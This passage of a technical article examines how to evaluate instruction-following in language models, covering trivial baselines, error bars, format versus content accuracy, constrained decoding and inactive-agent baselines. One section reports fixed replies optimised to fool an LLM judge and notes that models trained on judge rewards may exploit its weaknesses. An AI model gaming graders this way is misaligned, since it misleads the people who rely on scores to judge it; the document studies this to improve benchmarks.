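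Normalizing each task separately can also give a different result from normalizing the average scores. Suppose a model scores 85 on a rewriting task with a baseline of 80 and a ceiling of 90, and 80 on an entailment task with a baseline of 50 and the same ceiling. Its normalized gains are 0.50 and 0.75, which average 0.63, but normalizing the average scores gives 0.70. Separate normalization gives both tasks equal weight, which is usually desirable, but it becomes unstable when the baseline is close to the ceiling. With a baseline of 80 and a ceiling of 82, a single point of ROUGE-L changes the normalized gain by 0.5, so the raw difference is more informative for such tasks.

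### A procedure for comparing a model with the baselines

The following steps need only the benchmark's items and the ability to run the model twice.

1. Score the model and the baselines on the same items with the same code.
2. Choose the strongest trivial baseline for each task before looking at the test scores.
3. Report classification and generation tasks separately.
4. Calculate the model's lead item by item, with its uncertainty across tasks.
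5. Remove the definition, keep the demonstrations and measure the model again.

Published scores are a poor substitute for new runs. When Wu and colleagues ran the public code for the 11-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct, they got 60.0 instead of the published 62.0. That difference lowers the model's normalized gain over the combined heuristic from 0.66 to 0.60.

The candidates for the strongest baseline are usually the copied input, a random label, the majority label and an answer copied from a demonstration. Picking whichever scores best on the test items makes the bound too high, because its score may be partly luck. Choosing the baseline on development items from the same task avoids this. If researchers also choose the best of many prompts for the model, the maximum random baseline of Yauney and Mimno is the fairer standard for guessing.

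Reporting each task type separately can explain a puzzling total. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) found that T0 scored 34.03 exact match on classification tasks, while random guessing scored 42.65. T0's low total on Super-NaturalInstructions thus includes a classification score below chance, which an average over both task types doesn't reveal.

### How certain is the lead?

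For the uncertainty, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working with differences on individual items. If $d_i$ is the model's score minus the baseline's on item $i$, and $\bar d$ is the mean over $n$ items, the standard error of the lead is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i - \bar d)^2}$$

Pairing the model's and the baseline's scores on each item reduces the uncertainty in the gain if both scores tend to be high on the same items. This is likely when the baseline copies the input, because a sentence with one small error is easy for a model to correct, and the unedited copy also scores high. Pairing doesn't help against random guessing on a single task, where the expected score is the same $1/m$ on every item. But using that expected score instead of the score from actual random guesses removes their random variation from the comparison.

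The formula assumes that the items are independent, and items from the same task are not. A model that misunderstands a definition may get all 100 items wrong. Miller treats related questions as clusters, and the effect can be large. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test with many questions about each passage, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. In an instruction-following benchmark the natural clusters are the tasks, because the question is how the model would do on new ones. If all $T$ tasks have the same number of items and $D_t$ is the mean lead on task $t$, Miller's clustered formula reduces to

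$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{tasks}} = \frac{1}{T}\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(D_t - \bar D)^2}$$

The same calculation works for the gain from the definition. If this gain varied across Yin and colleagues' 76 tasks with a standard deviation of 15 points, its standard error would be 1.7 points. T5-XL's gain of 9.37 would then be more than five standard errors from zero, and T5-Large's 3.99 a little more than two. BART-Large's 1.54 would be less than one standard error from zero and could easily be chance.

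Repeating the training with different seeds doesn't measure this uncertainty. Yin and colleagues report standard deviations of only 0.1 to 0.4 points across seeds on the official test set, but every run answered the same tasks. Sida Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes between noise due to the choice of questions and noise due to variation in a model's answers to the same question. New seeds reveal only the second kind. They are still worth running because this noise was usually the larger of the two in Wang's comparisons of pairs of models, and averaging over several answers reduces it.

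ROUGE-L gives partial credit, so tests designed for answers that are either right or wrong don't apply. One alternative is the paired bootstrap, which *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists as suitable for both kinds of score. Here one would draw 76 tasks at random with replacement, recalculate the average lead, repeat this several thousand times and look at the spread of those averages.

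### What each pattern of results supports

A model may or may not beat the trivial baseline, and it may or may not gain from the definition, so there are four possible patterns. "Yes" means the difference is clearly larger than its uncertainty.

| Beats the trivial baseline? | Does better with the definition? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model does more than copy or guess, and part of its score depends on the definition |
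| Yes | No | The demonstrations and the input are enough for this score |
| No | Yes | The definition affects the answers, but the score is no evidence that the model does the task |
| No | No | The score gives no evidence that the model follows instructions |

T5-XL fits the pattern in the top row on both task types. This is the best result these comparisons can give, but it doesn't show which part of the definition the model used. Finding that out requires testing versions such as the shuffled definition and the short form.

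BART-Large's generation scores fit the next row, since they beat copying by 4.85 but gain only 0.36 from the definition. A small gain like this can also mean that either the definition or the examples would have been enough alone. *Are Small Language Models Ready to Compete with Large Language Models* (2024) reports such a case for Mistral-7B-Instruct, whose score on social-media tasks rose from 82.27 to 91.58 with only a definition and to 93.17 with only two examples.

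On classification, BART-Large gained 3.15 points from the definition and still scored below guessing. Huynh (2026), in *Consistency Without Alignment*, similarly found that models responded to their input but often did no better than random choice. Seven language models had to hint at a hidden pair of objects by choosing from a short fixed menu, such as a list of sizes. The menu was short enough for Huynh to calculate exactly where a random chooser would fall on a scale between picking the best-fitting option and picking the one that best singles out the pair. Huynh scored each model's choices by three rules, which gave 21 results. The choice depended on the hidden pair in all 21, but in 8 the model's position on the scale was not statistically distinguishable from random choice, and in 5 the model described the pair worse than a random chooser would.

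Although the test changed the input, not the instruction, the same reasoning applies to removing a definition. A change in the answers shows that the model responds to the text, but only an independent baseline can show whether it responds well.

Definitions can also raise the average score while lowering scores on some tasks. According to *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025), explicit label definitions helped greatly in specialized fields but could interfere with what models already knew about common language tasks. Adding examples to the definitions worsened results on those common tasks further.

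The pattern can also show that a gain doesn't come from reading instructions. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT write step-by-step instructions for every task and trained Tk-Instruct further with them. The 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 54.4 to 56.3. With the same training, it still scored 56.0 when they left the steps out of the test prompts, so having the steps at test time added only 0.3 of the 1.9 points. The other 1.6 came from training, and some of that may be due to two more passes through the data.

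### Does the combined heuristic know too much?

The combined heuristic uses the label list, as any random-label baseline does, and it also uses information about which tasks have one. One could object that a model shouldn't have to beat a procedure given this much information, and that T0's negative gain therefore reflects an unfair comparison.

But the help matters little when the prompt contains demonstrations, because copying a demonstrated label does about as well as drawing from the list. The demonstrations also usually show the task type, since their answers are either short labels or longer text. A program could copy a demonstration's answer when both answers are one or two words long and copy the input otherwise. It would mistake word analogies for classification, because their answers are short but don't come from a fixed list, but copying the input would score almost nothing on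 them either. Such a program should come close to 38.61 using only the input and the two demonstrations, all of which Wang and colleagues also gave T0, along with the definition.

One can also give the model the label list that the random-label heuristic uses. The short form in Yin and colleagues' experiment does this, and with it T5-XL scored 20.07 points above random labels on classification and T5-Large 5.91 points above. BART-Large scored 52.70, still slightly below the 53.36 for random labels, so a missing list can't be the only reason for its poor result on classification.

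The objection does hold against the stronger conclusion that a model scoring below the heuristic understands less than a program that guesses. The model may have lost points because of the form of its answers. Kung and Peng raised T0 above random guessing on classification just by restricting its output to the permitted labels. A negative gain means the score is no evidence that the model follows instructions, though it may still be able to.

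The objection is also stronger against baselines that use the test answers, such as the best constant label or the best heuristic for each task chosen by test score. They are useful for measuring how much of a benchmark's score a system can get without doing the tasks, but a model that scores just below one of them may still have done better than any shortcut it could have found in its prompt.

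## Separating knowledge of the answer format from understanding of the task

On a classification task, exact match gives zero both for a wrong label and for an answer that isn't a permitted label. When the score rises after training, the model may have become better at choosing between the labels, or it may only have learned to answer with one of them.

Splitting the score in two separates these effects. Let $f$ be format correctness, the share of outputs that are permitted labels, whether right or wrong, and let $a$ be the share of those permitted labels that are right. Then

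$$\text{exact match} = f \times a$$

A model with $f = 0.5$ and $a = 0.6$ scores 30%. If it learned to write a permitted label every time but chose among the labels no better than before, it would score 60%.

### One training instance per task

Kung and Peng measured format correctness and exact match on the classification tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions, before and after instruction tuning. They trained T5-Large on 756 English tasks, starting with a single instance of each, and tested it on tasks it had not seen.

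| | Format correctness | Exact match | Right among permitted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction tuning | 27% | 12.78% | 47% |
| One training instance per task | 97% | 43% | 44% |
| Random guessing from the label list | 100% | 42.6% | 42.6% |

The last column is exact match divided by format correctness, which gives the share of correct answers among outputs that use a permitted label. This share did not rise after training, although exact match more than tripled. The whole gain of 30 points can come from the model writing permitted labels more often, and it brings the model only to the level of random guessing.

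The untuned model wrote a permitted label on about a quarter of the items. These may have come mostly from tasks with two labels, where a guess is right half the time, so the 47% doesn't mean that the model chose better.

With 200 instances per task, exact match rose another nine points to 52%. Most of that gain must come from choosing better answers, because raising format correctness from 97% to 100% would add only about one point at the earlier accuracy. Kung and Peng's conclusion that most of the improvement may come from learning the output format therefore applies best to training on very little data.

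### Training on label lists instead of definitions

Kung and Peng also changed the task definitions to find out what a model uses during training. In one task, the model has to read a short story with two possible middles and pick the one that makes the story implausible, answering 1 or 2. They cut the definition of this task down to "Label: 1. Label: 2." For a navigation task, where the answer is a sequence of actions, they kept only the list of actions. If a definition contained no labels, as in all generation tasks, they deleted it.

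They trained and tested T5-Large with these simplified definitions and two demonstrations. It did almost as well as with full definitions on both task types, whether it had 10 or 800 training instances per task. They later repeated the experiment with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and one demonstration:

| LLaMA | Classification (exact match) | Generation (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|
| Not trained on the benchmark, full definitions | 4.40 | 14.31 |
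| Trained and tested with full definitions | 59.19 | 48.80 |
| Trained and tested with simplified definitions | 56.61 | 45.75 |

With simplified definitions, LLaMA kept 95% of its gain on classification and 91% on generation. A 3-billion-parameter T0, retrained on its own collection of tasks, scored 60.69 with simplified prompts and 61.93 with the original ones.

On generation tasks, the simplified prompt was the same as in the no-definition baseline, so the model still had a demonstration to imitate. The small losses show that a full definition adds little to a label list and a demonstration once the model has trained without the definition.

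The choice of metric also affects the comparison. Full definitions had a slight advantage on classification when measured by ROUGE-L, and Kung and Peng traced part of it to a task about what a number in a text refers to. The answer to 94% of the items is "REFERENCE" followed by words from the text. Neither the model trained with full definitions nor the one trained with simplified definitions got any of these exactly right. But the task's full definition contains the word "reference" eight times, and the model trained with full definitions wrote "REFERENCE" in 55% of its answers, against 4% for the other model. Its ROUGE-L on the task was 33.8 points higher because the metric gives partial credit for matching words.

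### Training on wrong demonstrations

In a separate experiment, Kung and Peng kept the definition but replaced the demonstration with one whose answer had the right form but was wrong. For example, one task gives "soda : can. water : ?" and expects "bottle". A wrong demonstration might answer "envelope", which is also a container. That answer is invented for illustration, and the experiment used wrong answers supplied with the dataset.

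With at most 50 training instances per task, models trained on wrong demonstrations and tested with correct ones did almost as well as models trained on correct ones. With 200 instances, training on correct demonstrations gave a slight advantage.

Kung and Peng compared three models, one trained on correct demonstrations, one on wrong demonstrations and one on none. Wrong demonstrations at test time lowered the scores of all three, so even the model trained only on wrong demonstrations was evidently still using the link between input and answer.

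The model trained on correct demonstrations lost more than 20% on six tasks. Five were word analogies, and the sixth asked for a topic word related to a given fact. The answers to such tasks are short but don't come from a fixed list, and the demonstration shows which relation to apply. This explains the apparent conflict with Min and colleagues, who found that random labels did little damage to performance on classification and multiple-choice tasks. A wrong demonstration in those tasks still shows permitted answers, but in an analogy it shows the wrong relation.

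### Forcing a permitted label

*Constrained decoding* removes format errors without any training. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to the probabilities it assigns to all the tokens in its vocabulary. Constrained decoding sets the probability to zero for any token that can't lead to a permitted answer and rescales the rest. If the permitted answers are "Text one" and "Text two", the first word must be "Text" and the second must be "one" or "two".

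Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that this cannot lower expected accuracy if the prompt and any preceding reasoning stay the same and the right answer is among the permitted ones. Let $P(y)$ be the model's normal probability of writing the right answer $y$, which has $T$ tokens. Let $Z_t$ be the total probability of the permitted tokens at step $t$, after the earlier tokens of $y$. With the constraint, the probability becomes

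$$P_C(y) = \frac{P(y)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T}$$

No $Z_t$ is greater than 1, so $P_C(y)$ is at least $P(y)$. Suppose a model gives "1" a probability of 0.3, "0" a probability of 0.2 and words such as "The" the remaining 0.5. Allowing only "1" and "0" raises their probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. If "1" is right, expected accuracy doubles, although the ratio between the two probabilities is still three to two.

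Kung and Peng applied such a constraint to T0 and to a small Tk-Instruct with 770 million parameters, trained on ten instances per task.

| | Format correctness | Exact match | Exact match, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 100% | 42.65 | |
| T0 | 64.61% | 34.03 | 51.31 |
| Tk-Instruct, 770 million | 96.23% | 44.29 | 47.12 |

Without the constraint, T0 scored 10 points below Tk-Instruct on classification and below random guessing. With the constraint, T0 scored 4 points above Tk-Instruct and 9 points above random guessing. T0 had been making reasonable choices on many tasks, but more than a third of its answers were in a form that scored zero.

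The change in order applies only to this pair of models. T0's overall score matches the published score of its 11-billion-parameter version, so it was probably more than ten times as large as Tk-Instruct. Tk-Instruct also had little training, and the same kind of model reached 52% with 200 instances per task and no constraint. On generation tasks, which the constraint does not affect, T0 still scored far lower than Tk-Instruct (27.36 against 42.16). T0's overall ROUGE-L rose from 32.28 to 40.7, above the combined heuristic's 38.61 but below Tk-Instruct's 45.93.

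A constraint also gives the model information. T0 received the exact label list that the random guesser uses, which makes the comparison with guessing fairer but the score less typical of ordinary use. Nguyen and colleagues use such information deliberately. In one of their tasks, a model reasons freely about how to join the last letters of four words, and a second model then writes down the answer. Requiring the answer to have exactly four letters raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points for six Qwen models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, although the reasoning was the same.

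The guarantee no longer holds if the constraint stops the model from reasoning before it answers. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) tested small models that had to answer in JSON, a structured data format. Forcing them to write only a valid answer raised validity from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of right answers, including those in broken JSON, fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. The clearest losses were in arithmetic and in keeping track of objects, where working out the answer first is likely to help. When only valid outputs count, the scores are almost equal, at about 12% without the constraint and 11% with it, so perfect formatting can hide a loss in answer quality.

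### Does using the label list count as following the instruction?

A required output format is an instruction, although Kung and Peng describe the format as a superficial pattern. If a definition says to answer "1" or "2", a model that replies with a paragraph has not followed it. IFEval consists largely of such requirements. The test tasks were also new to the model, so it must have taken at least the unfamiliar labels from the prompt. Yin and colleagues' results support this, since removing the list of labels seriously hurt performance only when the labels had not appeared in training.

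A model that picks labels from the list at random has followed one part of the instruction, the sentence about the answer, but ignored the sentence about the story. The demonstrations usually show some of the labels too, so a model can give a permitted label without using the definition. Giving a permitted label is therefore poor evidence that the model can do a new task from its description, which is what people usually conclude from a benchmark score.

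*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) treats format as part of instruction following but scores it separately from content. Models have to list facts, such as the Academy Awards won by the film "All Quiet on the Western Front". One small Qwen model listed three awards, all wrong, and got full marks for format and zero for content. A larger one named all four awards and one that the film hadn't won, and added unrequested details under each. It got 0.89 for content and zero for format. A combined score would make it hard to see that these models failed in opposite ways.

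Kung and Peng's results include evidence that some models use more than the label list. They tested Alpaca, which had trained on 52,000 varied instructions but not on this benchmark. Simplifying the task definitions at test time lowered its exact match on classification from 45.08 to 41.66 and its ROUGE-L on generation from 44.40 to 34.80. For generation tasks, the simplified prompt omits the definition and keeps only a demonstration and the input, so Alpaca had been getting something from the definitions that it couldn't recover from one demonstration.

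Part of the 9.6 points may be due to the unfamiliar prompt. When Kung and Peng trained Alpaca on the benchmark, once with full definitions and once with simplified ones, the difference on generation was only 3.0 points. The training may have taught it to get more from demonstrations or made the shorter prompt familiar. Either way, the result for T5-Large doesn't hold for every instruction-tuned model. Kung and Peng also acknowledge that they tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters in their altered-definition experiments, and none trained from human feedback.

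### Training on answers without instructions

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) went further and removed instructions from training entirely. Ordinary instruction tuning raises the probability of each response given its instruction. Their *response tuning* replaces the instruction with an empty string, so the model trains on 1,030 good answers without seeing the questions. At test time it gets the instruction as usual.

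In a blog post, also titled *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt recalls expecting the response-tuned models to produce nonsense, but they answered a wide range of requests sensibly. On AlpacaEval, where a language model picks the better of two replies, they won about 43% of comparisons with models trained on the same answers with their instructions; equal quality would give 50%. Hewitt and colleagues also trained models on a single kind of task and compared them with the instruction-tuned models.

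| Training data | Llama-2-7B wins | OLMo-7B wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Varied answers without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Maths word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

One possible explanation is that answers often begin by restating the question, which would let the model learn the link between the two. Hewitt and colleagues estimated that slightly under 10% of the answers do this. Removing most of these restatements left OLMo's win rate almost unchanged, at 43.3%.

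They then tested whether models already link instructions to responses before tuning. For pairs of instructions, they checked whether a model gives the right response a higher probability than the response to the other instruction. The base Llama did so 80.4% of the time and the instruction-tuned one 77.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. Base models can therefore usually match a response to its instruction, but they fail to generate it because they assign a higher probability to other text, such as another question.

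Simple changes can make good answers more probable. Hewitt and colleagues wrote three rules that adjust the base Llama's probabilities at each step. The rules make ending the reply more likely as it gets longer, change the scores of 15 fixed tokens and penalize repeated tokens. None of them depends on what the instruction asks for, yet the adjusted model won 24.4% of comparisons, ten times as many as the base model.

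Training doesn't need to include examples that pair instructions with answers, because pretraining has already taught the model much of the link between them. The pairs still help, since 43% is less than 50%. The varied answers also teach more than a format, because models trained on poems answered ordinary questions in prose.

The response-tuned model was given the full instruction at test time and needed it to answer a question about the names of US states. The results therefore do not show that a model can ignore its prompt. Leaving instructions out of training tests where an ability comes from, but to test whether the model uses instructions, they have to be left out of the prompt. Kung and Peng's main experiment replaced the full definitions in both the training and the test prompts, so it does not show whether a model trained on simplified definitions would have followed a full one.

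### How much instruction tuning adds to newer models

*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) supports the idea that instruction tuning often makes an existing ability easier to see. Drożdż and Heilbron gave models short stories in which people move objects around, and tested whether the models knew where an object ended up. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by as much as 52.4 points when the models had to answer a question, but brought no improvement when the test compared the probabilities of right and wrong endings to a sentence. On this second measure, the smallest model, OLMo 2 with a billion parameters, fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. On a benchmark that accepts only written answers, the first result would have looked like a large gain in understanding.

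In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues estimate how much information it takes to bring out such an ability. They look for the shortest program that reaches a given score when it can call the model. The program may contain a prompt, compressed training data or a small set of extra weights. To reach its best IFEval score, the pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes. After the developers' post-training, which includes instruction tuning, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference to the score.

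Both figures are upper limits, because a shorter program may exist. The post-training data included training data for IFEval, so part of the effect may be specific to that benchmark. As a lower bound, Vergara-Browne and colleagues adapted a copy of Olmo3-7B with random weights, which had never learned any language. It scored 26.6% on IFEval, compared with 1.1% on a set of school maths problems. The best score with the pretrained model was 68.5%. Presumably some IFEval constraints, such as leaving out a word or punctuation mark, are easy to meet without understanding anything.

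Instruction tuning does not always improve format more than content. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran compared base and tuned versions of recent Qwen models on their list questions, with these results:

| | Content score | Format correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B, base | 4.9 | 55.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, tuned | 8.3 | 62.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, tuned, reasoning on | 11.4 | 87.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B, base | 8.6 | 52.0 |
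| Qwen 3.5 35B, tuned | 13.4 | 51.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B, tuned, reasoning on | 18.2 | 90.1 |

In the larger model, tuning raised the content score by more than half and left format correctness unchanged, the opposite of what Kung and Peng found with T5. However, only the base models had demonstrations in their prompts. The tuned model therefore produced about as many well-formed lists from a description as the base model did by imitating examples, which is itself a gain in following instructions. The content score also isn't fully independent of format, because a program has to find the list items before a judge can grade them.

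Differences in method can also hide or reverse a gain from instruction tuning. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) compared 16 models on maths and medical calculations, counting an item as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. On the medical questions without demonstrations, the base version of the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2 scored 76.22% and the tuned version 70.11%. But the base models started their attempts with different first words, while the tuned models sampled at random. If the first method produces more varied answers, it has an advantage when only one of 20 has to be right, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning. On one set of maths problems, replacing the standard grader with another reduced the base version of Qwen3-14B's lead over the tuned version from 10.8 points to 0.8.

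### Format gains from reinforcement learning

The same problem arises when developers train models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This training often also raises scores on unrelated multiple-choice tests, which developers may take as a sign that the model reasons better in general. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, examined how much of this gain depends on the program that extracts the answer from the model's text.

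On one science question, the base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." After reinforcement learning, the model put the letter B in a LaTeX box, a common way to mark a final answer in mathematics. Both answers were right, but a program that reads only the box gave the base model zero. Across 500 such questions, the gain from reinforcement learning was 30.6 points with this program. It was 9.8 points on the same outputs with Lyu's program, which accepts a clearly stated answer in the box or in the text. Lyu calls the difference of 20.8 points, or 68% of the 30.6-point gain, the format gain.

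Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice tests, the format gain made up 82% of the total gain. The share was 77% when language models, rather than Lyu's program, read the replies, and still 79% when the prompt explicitly asked for a box. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for mathematics. Training on school problems raised accuracy on a harder set by 13 points when only answers in the trained format counted, and by 3 points when other formats counted too.

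The 82% is not a general estimate for reinforcement learning. Lyu generated new outputs with two prompts and did not reproduce the developers' published evaluations. When the 500 science questions were scored with a program from the Qwen2.5-Math project, which also looks for letters in the text, the gain was only 1.0 point, so even Lyu's 9.8 was too high there. For a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained by another method, the format gain was only 2.1% of the total. The base model in that pair already used the box when asked, so it had little left to learn about the format.

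Unlike constrained decoding, Lyu's method leaves the model's answers unchanged and needs no access to its probabilities. Anyone with stored outputs can rescore them with a second program. Lyu also recommends reporting how often the scoring program finds any answer in the base model's text, which developers can measure before training.

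## Fixed replies and inactive agents as baselines

Many current benchmarks test whether a model can write an essay, make a plan or change a database, so there is no input worth copying and no list of labels to guess from. For these tasks, researchers use other trivial baselines, such as giving the same fixed reply to every prompt. Another is a model's ordinary reply when the constraint being tested is left out of the prompt. For agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, the simplest baseline is an agent that does nothing.

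### One reply to every prompt

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested fixed replies on the 805 requests of AlpacaEval 2.0, where a version of GPT-4 judges each reply against one from a reference model. The win rate is usually adjusted for length because judges tend to favor long replies.

The plain fixed replies were short texts unrelated to the request and written to persuade the judge, for example by saying that the reply was accurate, relevant and complete. The ones Zheng and colleagues quote had adjusted win rates between 0.0% and 0.6%. A neutral text such as "Thank you for your question" would presumably do no better, so the lower bound on this benchmark is close to zero. A fixed reply optimised against the judge reached 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model at the time.

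The plain reply's score shows how many points a useless system gets when nobody is trying to cheat, while the optimised reply's score shows how badly someone can mislead the judge on purpose. If nobody has tuned a model against the judge, the plain reply is the right baseline, and a model that wins 50% of comparisons is far above it. The choice is less clear when a developer trains a model on rewards from a similar judge, because the model may learn to exploit some of the judge's weaknesses without anyone intending it. A low score for plain replies doesn't rule this out.

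The lower bound also depends on the scale and the prompts. On MT-Bench, a judge scores each reply from 1 to 10, so even the worst reply gets 1. On a test of only harmful requests that a model should refuse, a fixed refusal could get full marks.

### Constraints that a reply meets by default

A fixed reply can also earn many points when a program checks the constraints. IFEval has 25 types of constraint, and researchers report both the share of constraints a model meets and the share of prompts on which it meets all of them (*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, 2026).

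One constraint forbids commas. The program checks the reply for commas, so a reply without any passes whether or not the model was following the constraint. The table compares a fixed reply, "Pick me!", with an ordinary essay by a model that wasn't given the constraint.

| Constraint | "Pick me!" | Ordinary essay |
|---|---|---|
| Use no commas | Pass | Almost always fail |
| Use at most three sentences | Pass | Fail |
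| Do not include the word "AI" | Pass | Depends on the topic |
| Use only lowercase letters | Fail | Fail |
| Write the whole answer in JSON | Fail | Fail |

The fixed reply passes because it is short, but a judge of the main task would reject it. The essay is the more informative baseline because it does the main task, so it shows how often a useful reply meets the constraint by accident. Unlike a reply with the constraint's text pasted in, the essay can't have taken anything from the constraint.

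Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, used part of IFEval to measure how often models meet a constraint that isn't in the prompt. They needed this baseline to test activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations so that it follows a constraint without a written instruction. They removed the constraint on the answer's format from 163 prompts and tested four models with at most 9 billion parameters. The models met the missing constraint about 10% of the time, compared with 60% to 90% when the prompt included it. Steering without the written constraint raised the rate to about 30%.

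On these prompts, 50 to 80 points of the pass rate depend on the text of the constraint. But most of the 163 prompts ask for something unusual, such as JSON, quotation marks around the whole answer or a reply in Punjabi. They don't include length limits or forbidden words, which ordinary replies probably satisfy more often, so the 10% is not an estimate for IFEval as a whole. Newer models may also behave differently by default. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) uses the same control, with neither steering nor a written constraint, on IFEval's format prompts.

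The default rate also depends on which of the two scores one uses. According to *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), 56.4% of IFEval prompts have one constraint, 33.1% have two and 10.5% have three. If a reply meets each constraint by default with probability $q$, independently of the others, the probability that it meets all the constraints in a prompt is on average

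$$0.564\,q + 0.331\,q^2 + 0.105\,q^3$$

For $q = 0.1$ this is 6%, and for $q = 0.5$ it is 38%. In practice, replies nearly always meet some constraints and almost never meet others, so running the model without the constraints gives a better estimate than the formula.

Each model needs its own run, because the default rate depends on how the model usually writes. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) gives pass rates for two models that were told to avoid certain punctuation marks, each based on 120 replies:

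| Constraint | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No commas | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| No colons | 65.8% | 96.7% |
| No semicolons | 100.0% | 83.3% |

Llama often broke the ban on colons because it habitually writes headings like "Step 1:". Its 100% compliance with the semicolon ban may be weak evidence of instruction following, since many replies contain no semicolons anyway. Only a run without the constraint could show how much difference the instruction made. The paper also found that answer quality collapsed under such constraints, even in replies that met them.

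### Removing constraints that are too easy

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) used the default rate to choose the constraints for their benchmark. They took constraints from real conversations with chatbots and had four small models answer 100 tasks without being given the constraints. Three judge models checked whether the replies happened to meet each constraint. They kept a constraint only if every judge found that at least 70% of the replies failed it. This removes constraints such as "Answer in proper English", which most models meet without being told. Sharma and colleagues used a similar test on their shared constraints, but made the easy ones harder instead of discarding them.

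The 70% rule holds the true default rate only approximately to 30%. In a separate test, the most accurate of the three judges recognized 91.1% of the replies that met a constraint and wrongly accepted 1.3% of those that didn't. With these error rates, a constraint that 32% of replies really meet would appear to have a default rate of 30%. This error is small. The models under test may also have different habits from the four small models that wrote the replies, which is a bigger source of uncertainty.

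Filtering out requests for things a model would do anyway makes a benchmark a better test of whether the model responds to the request. But people often make such requests, so the filtered benchmark underestimates how often users get what they asked for.

This matters for the main experiment in *SEQUOR*, which tests whether models still follow a constraint after 50 turns of conversation. A model that stops taking a constraint into account will still satisfy it at its default rate, which may be well above zero. If the constraint were "Answer in proper English", the model would keep scoring near 100% and the benchmark would not detect the failure. With the filtered constraints, average accuracy on a single constraint fell by 26% between the first and last turns.

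### Agents that do nothing

An agent that does nothing can earn points if a benchmark checks only the final state of the agent's environment. In tau-bench, an agent handles customer service for an airline or a shop by talking to a simulated customer and looking up and changing records in a database. It must also follow the company's rules. The benchmark compares the final database with the correct one and, on some tasks, also checks whether the agent's replies contain required text.

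Some customers ask for things that the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should decline, so the correct final database is the same as the initial one. If the task has no required text either, an agent that stops immediately passes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, measured how much credit this gives to an agent that does nothing, and to one that outputs the entire database:

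| tau-bench tasks | Does nothing | Outputs the entire database |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 38% | 40% |
| Retail | 6.0% | 9.6% |

The second agent scores a little higher because it also passes tasks where the required text is an entry in the database. On the airline tasks, an agent that did nothing outscored an agent based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

The inactive agent has another advantage when a benchmark runs each task several times and counts only the tasks that an agent solves on every attempt. A real agent may succeed once and fail the next time, so its score tends to fall as the number of attempts grows. The inactive agent stays at 38% because it does the same thing on every attempt.

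The GPT-4o agent may still be more useful than the inactive agent, despite scoring only 35%. Suppose there are 100 airline tasks, of which 62 require a change to the database and 38 require none. An agent that solves half of the first group (31 tasks) and 4 of the second also scores 35%, although it almost always makes changes that it should have refused to make. The inactive agent solves none of the first group and all of the second. Reporting separate scores for the two groups would show this difference, as Super-NaturalInstructions does for classification and generation.

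The problem also occurs when a language model grades the agent's answer. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, includes tasks whose reference answer is "N/A". Its judge accepted an empty reply as correct on these tasks, and Zhu and colleagues found that a do-nothing agent could pass about 4.4% of the benchmark.

### Telling a refusal from idleness

An agent that correctly handles the refund request looks up the booking, finds that the ticket is non-refundable and tells the customer. An idle agent leaves the database in the same state, so the benchmark needs other evidence to distinguish the two agents.

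When the agent should refuse a refund, a benchmark can check the reply for a statement that the refund isn't possible. An agent that says nothing would then fail, but one that sends the same polite refusal to every customer might pass. For such tasks, a stock refusal is a stronger trivial baseline than silence. The benchmark can also require the log to show that the agent looked up the booking. The stock refusal would then fail, but so could an agent that learned the ticket type from the customer.

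A benchmark can also pair each forbidden request with an almost identical permitted one, such as a refund on a refundable ticket, and give credit only if the agent handles both correctly. An agent that always refuses or always does nothing then scores zero, and the benchmark doesn't have to grade the reply.

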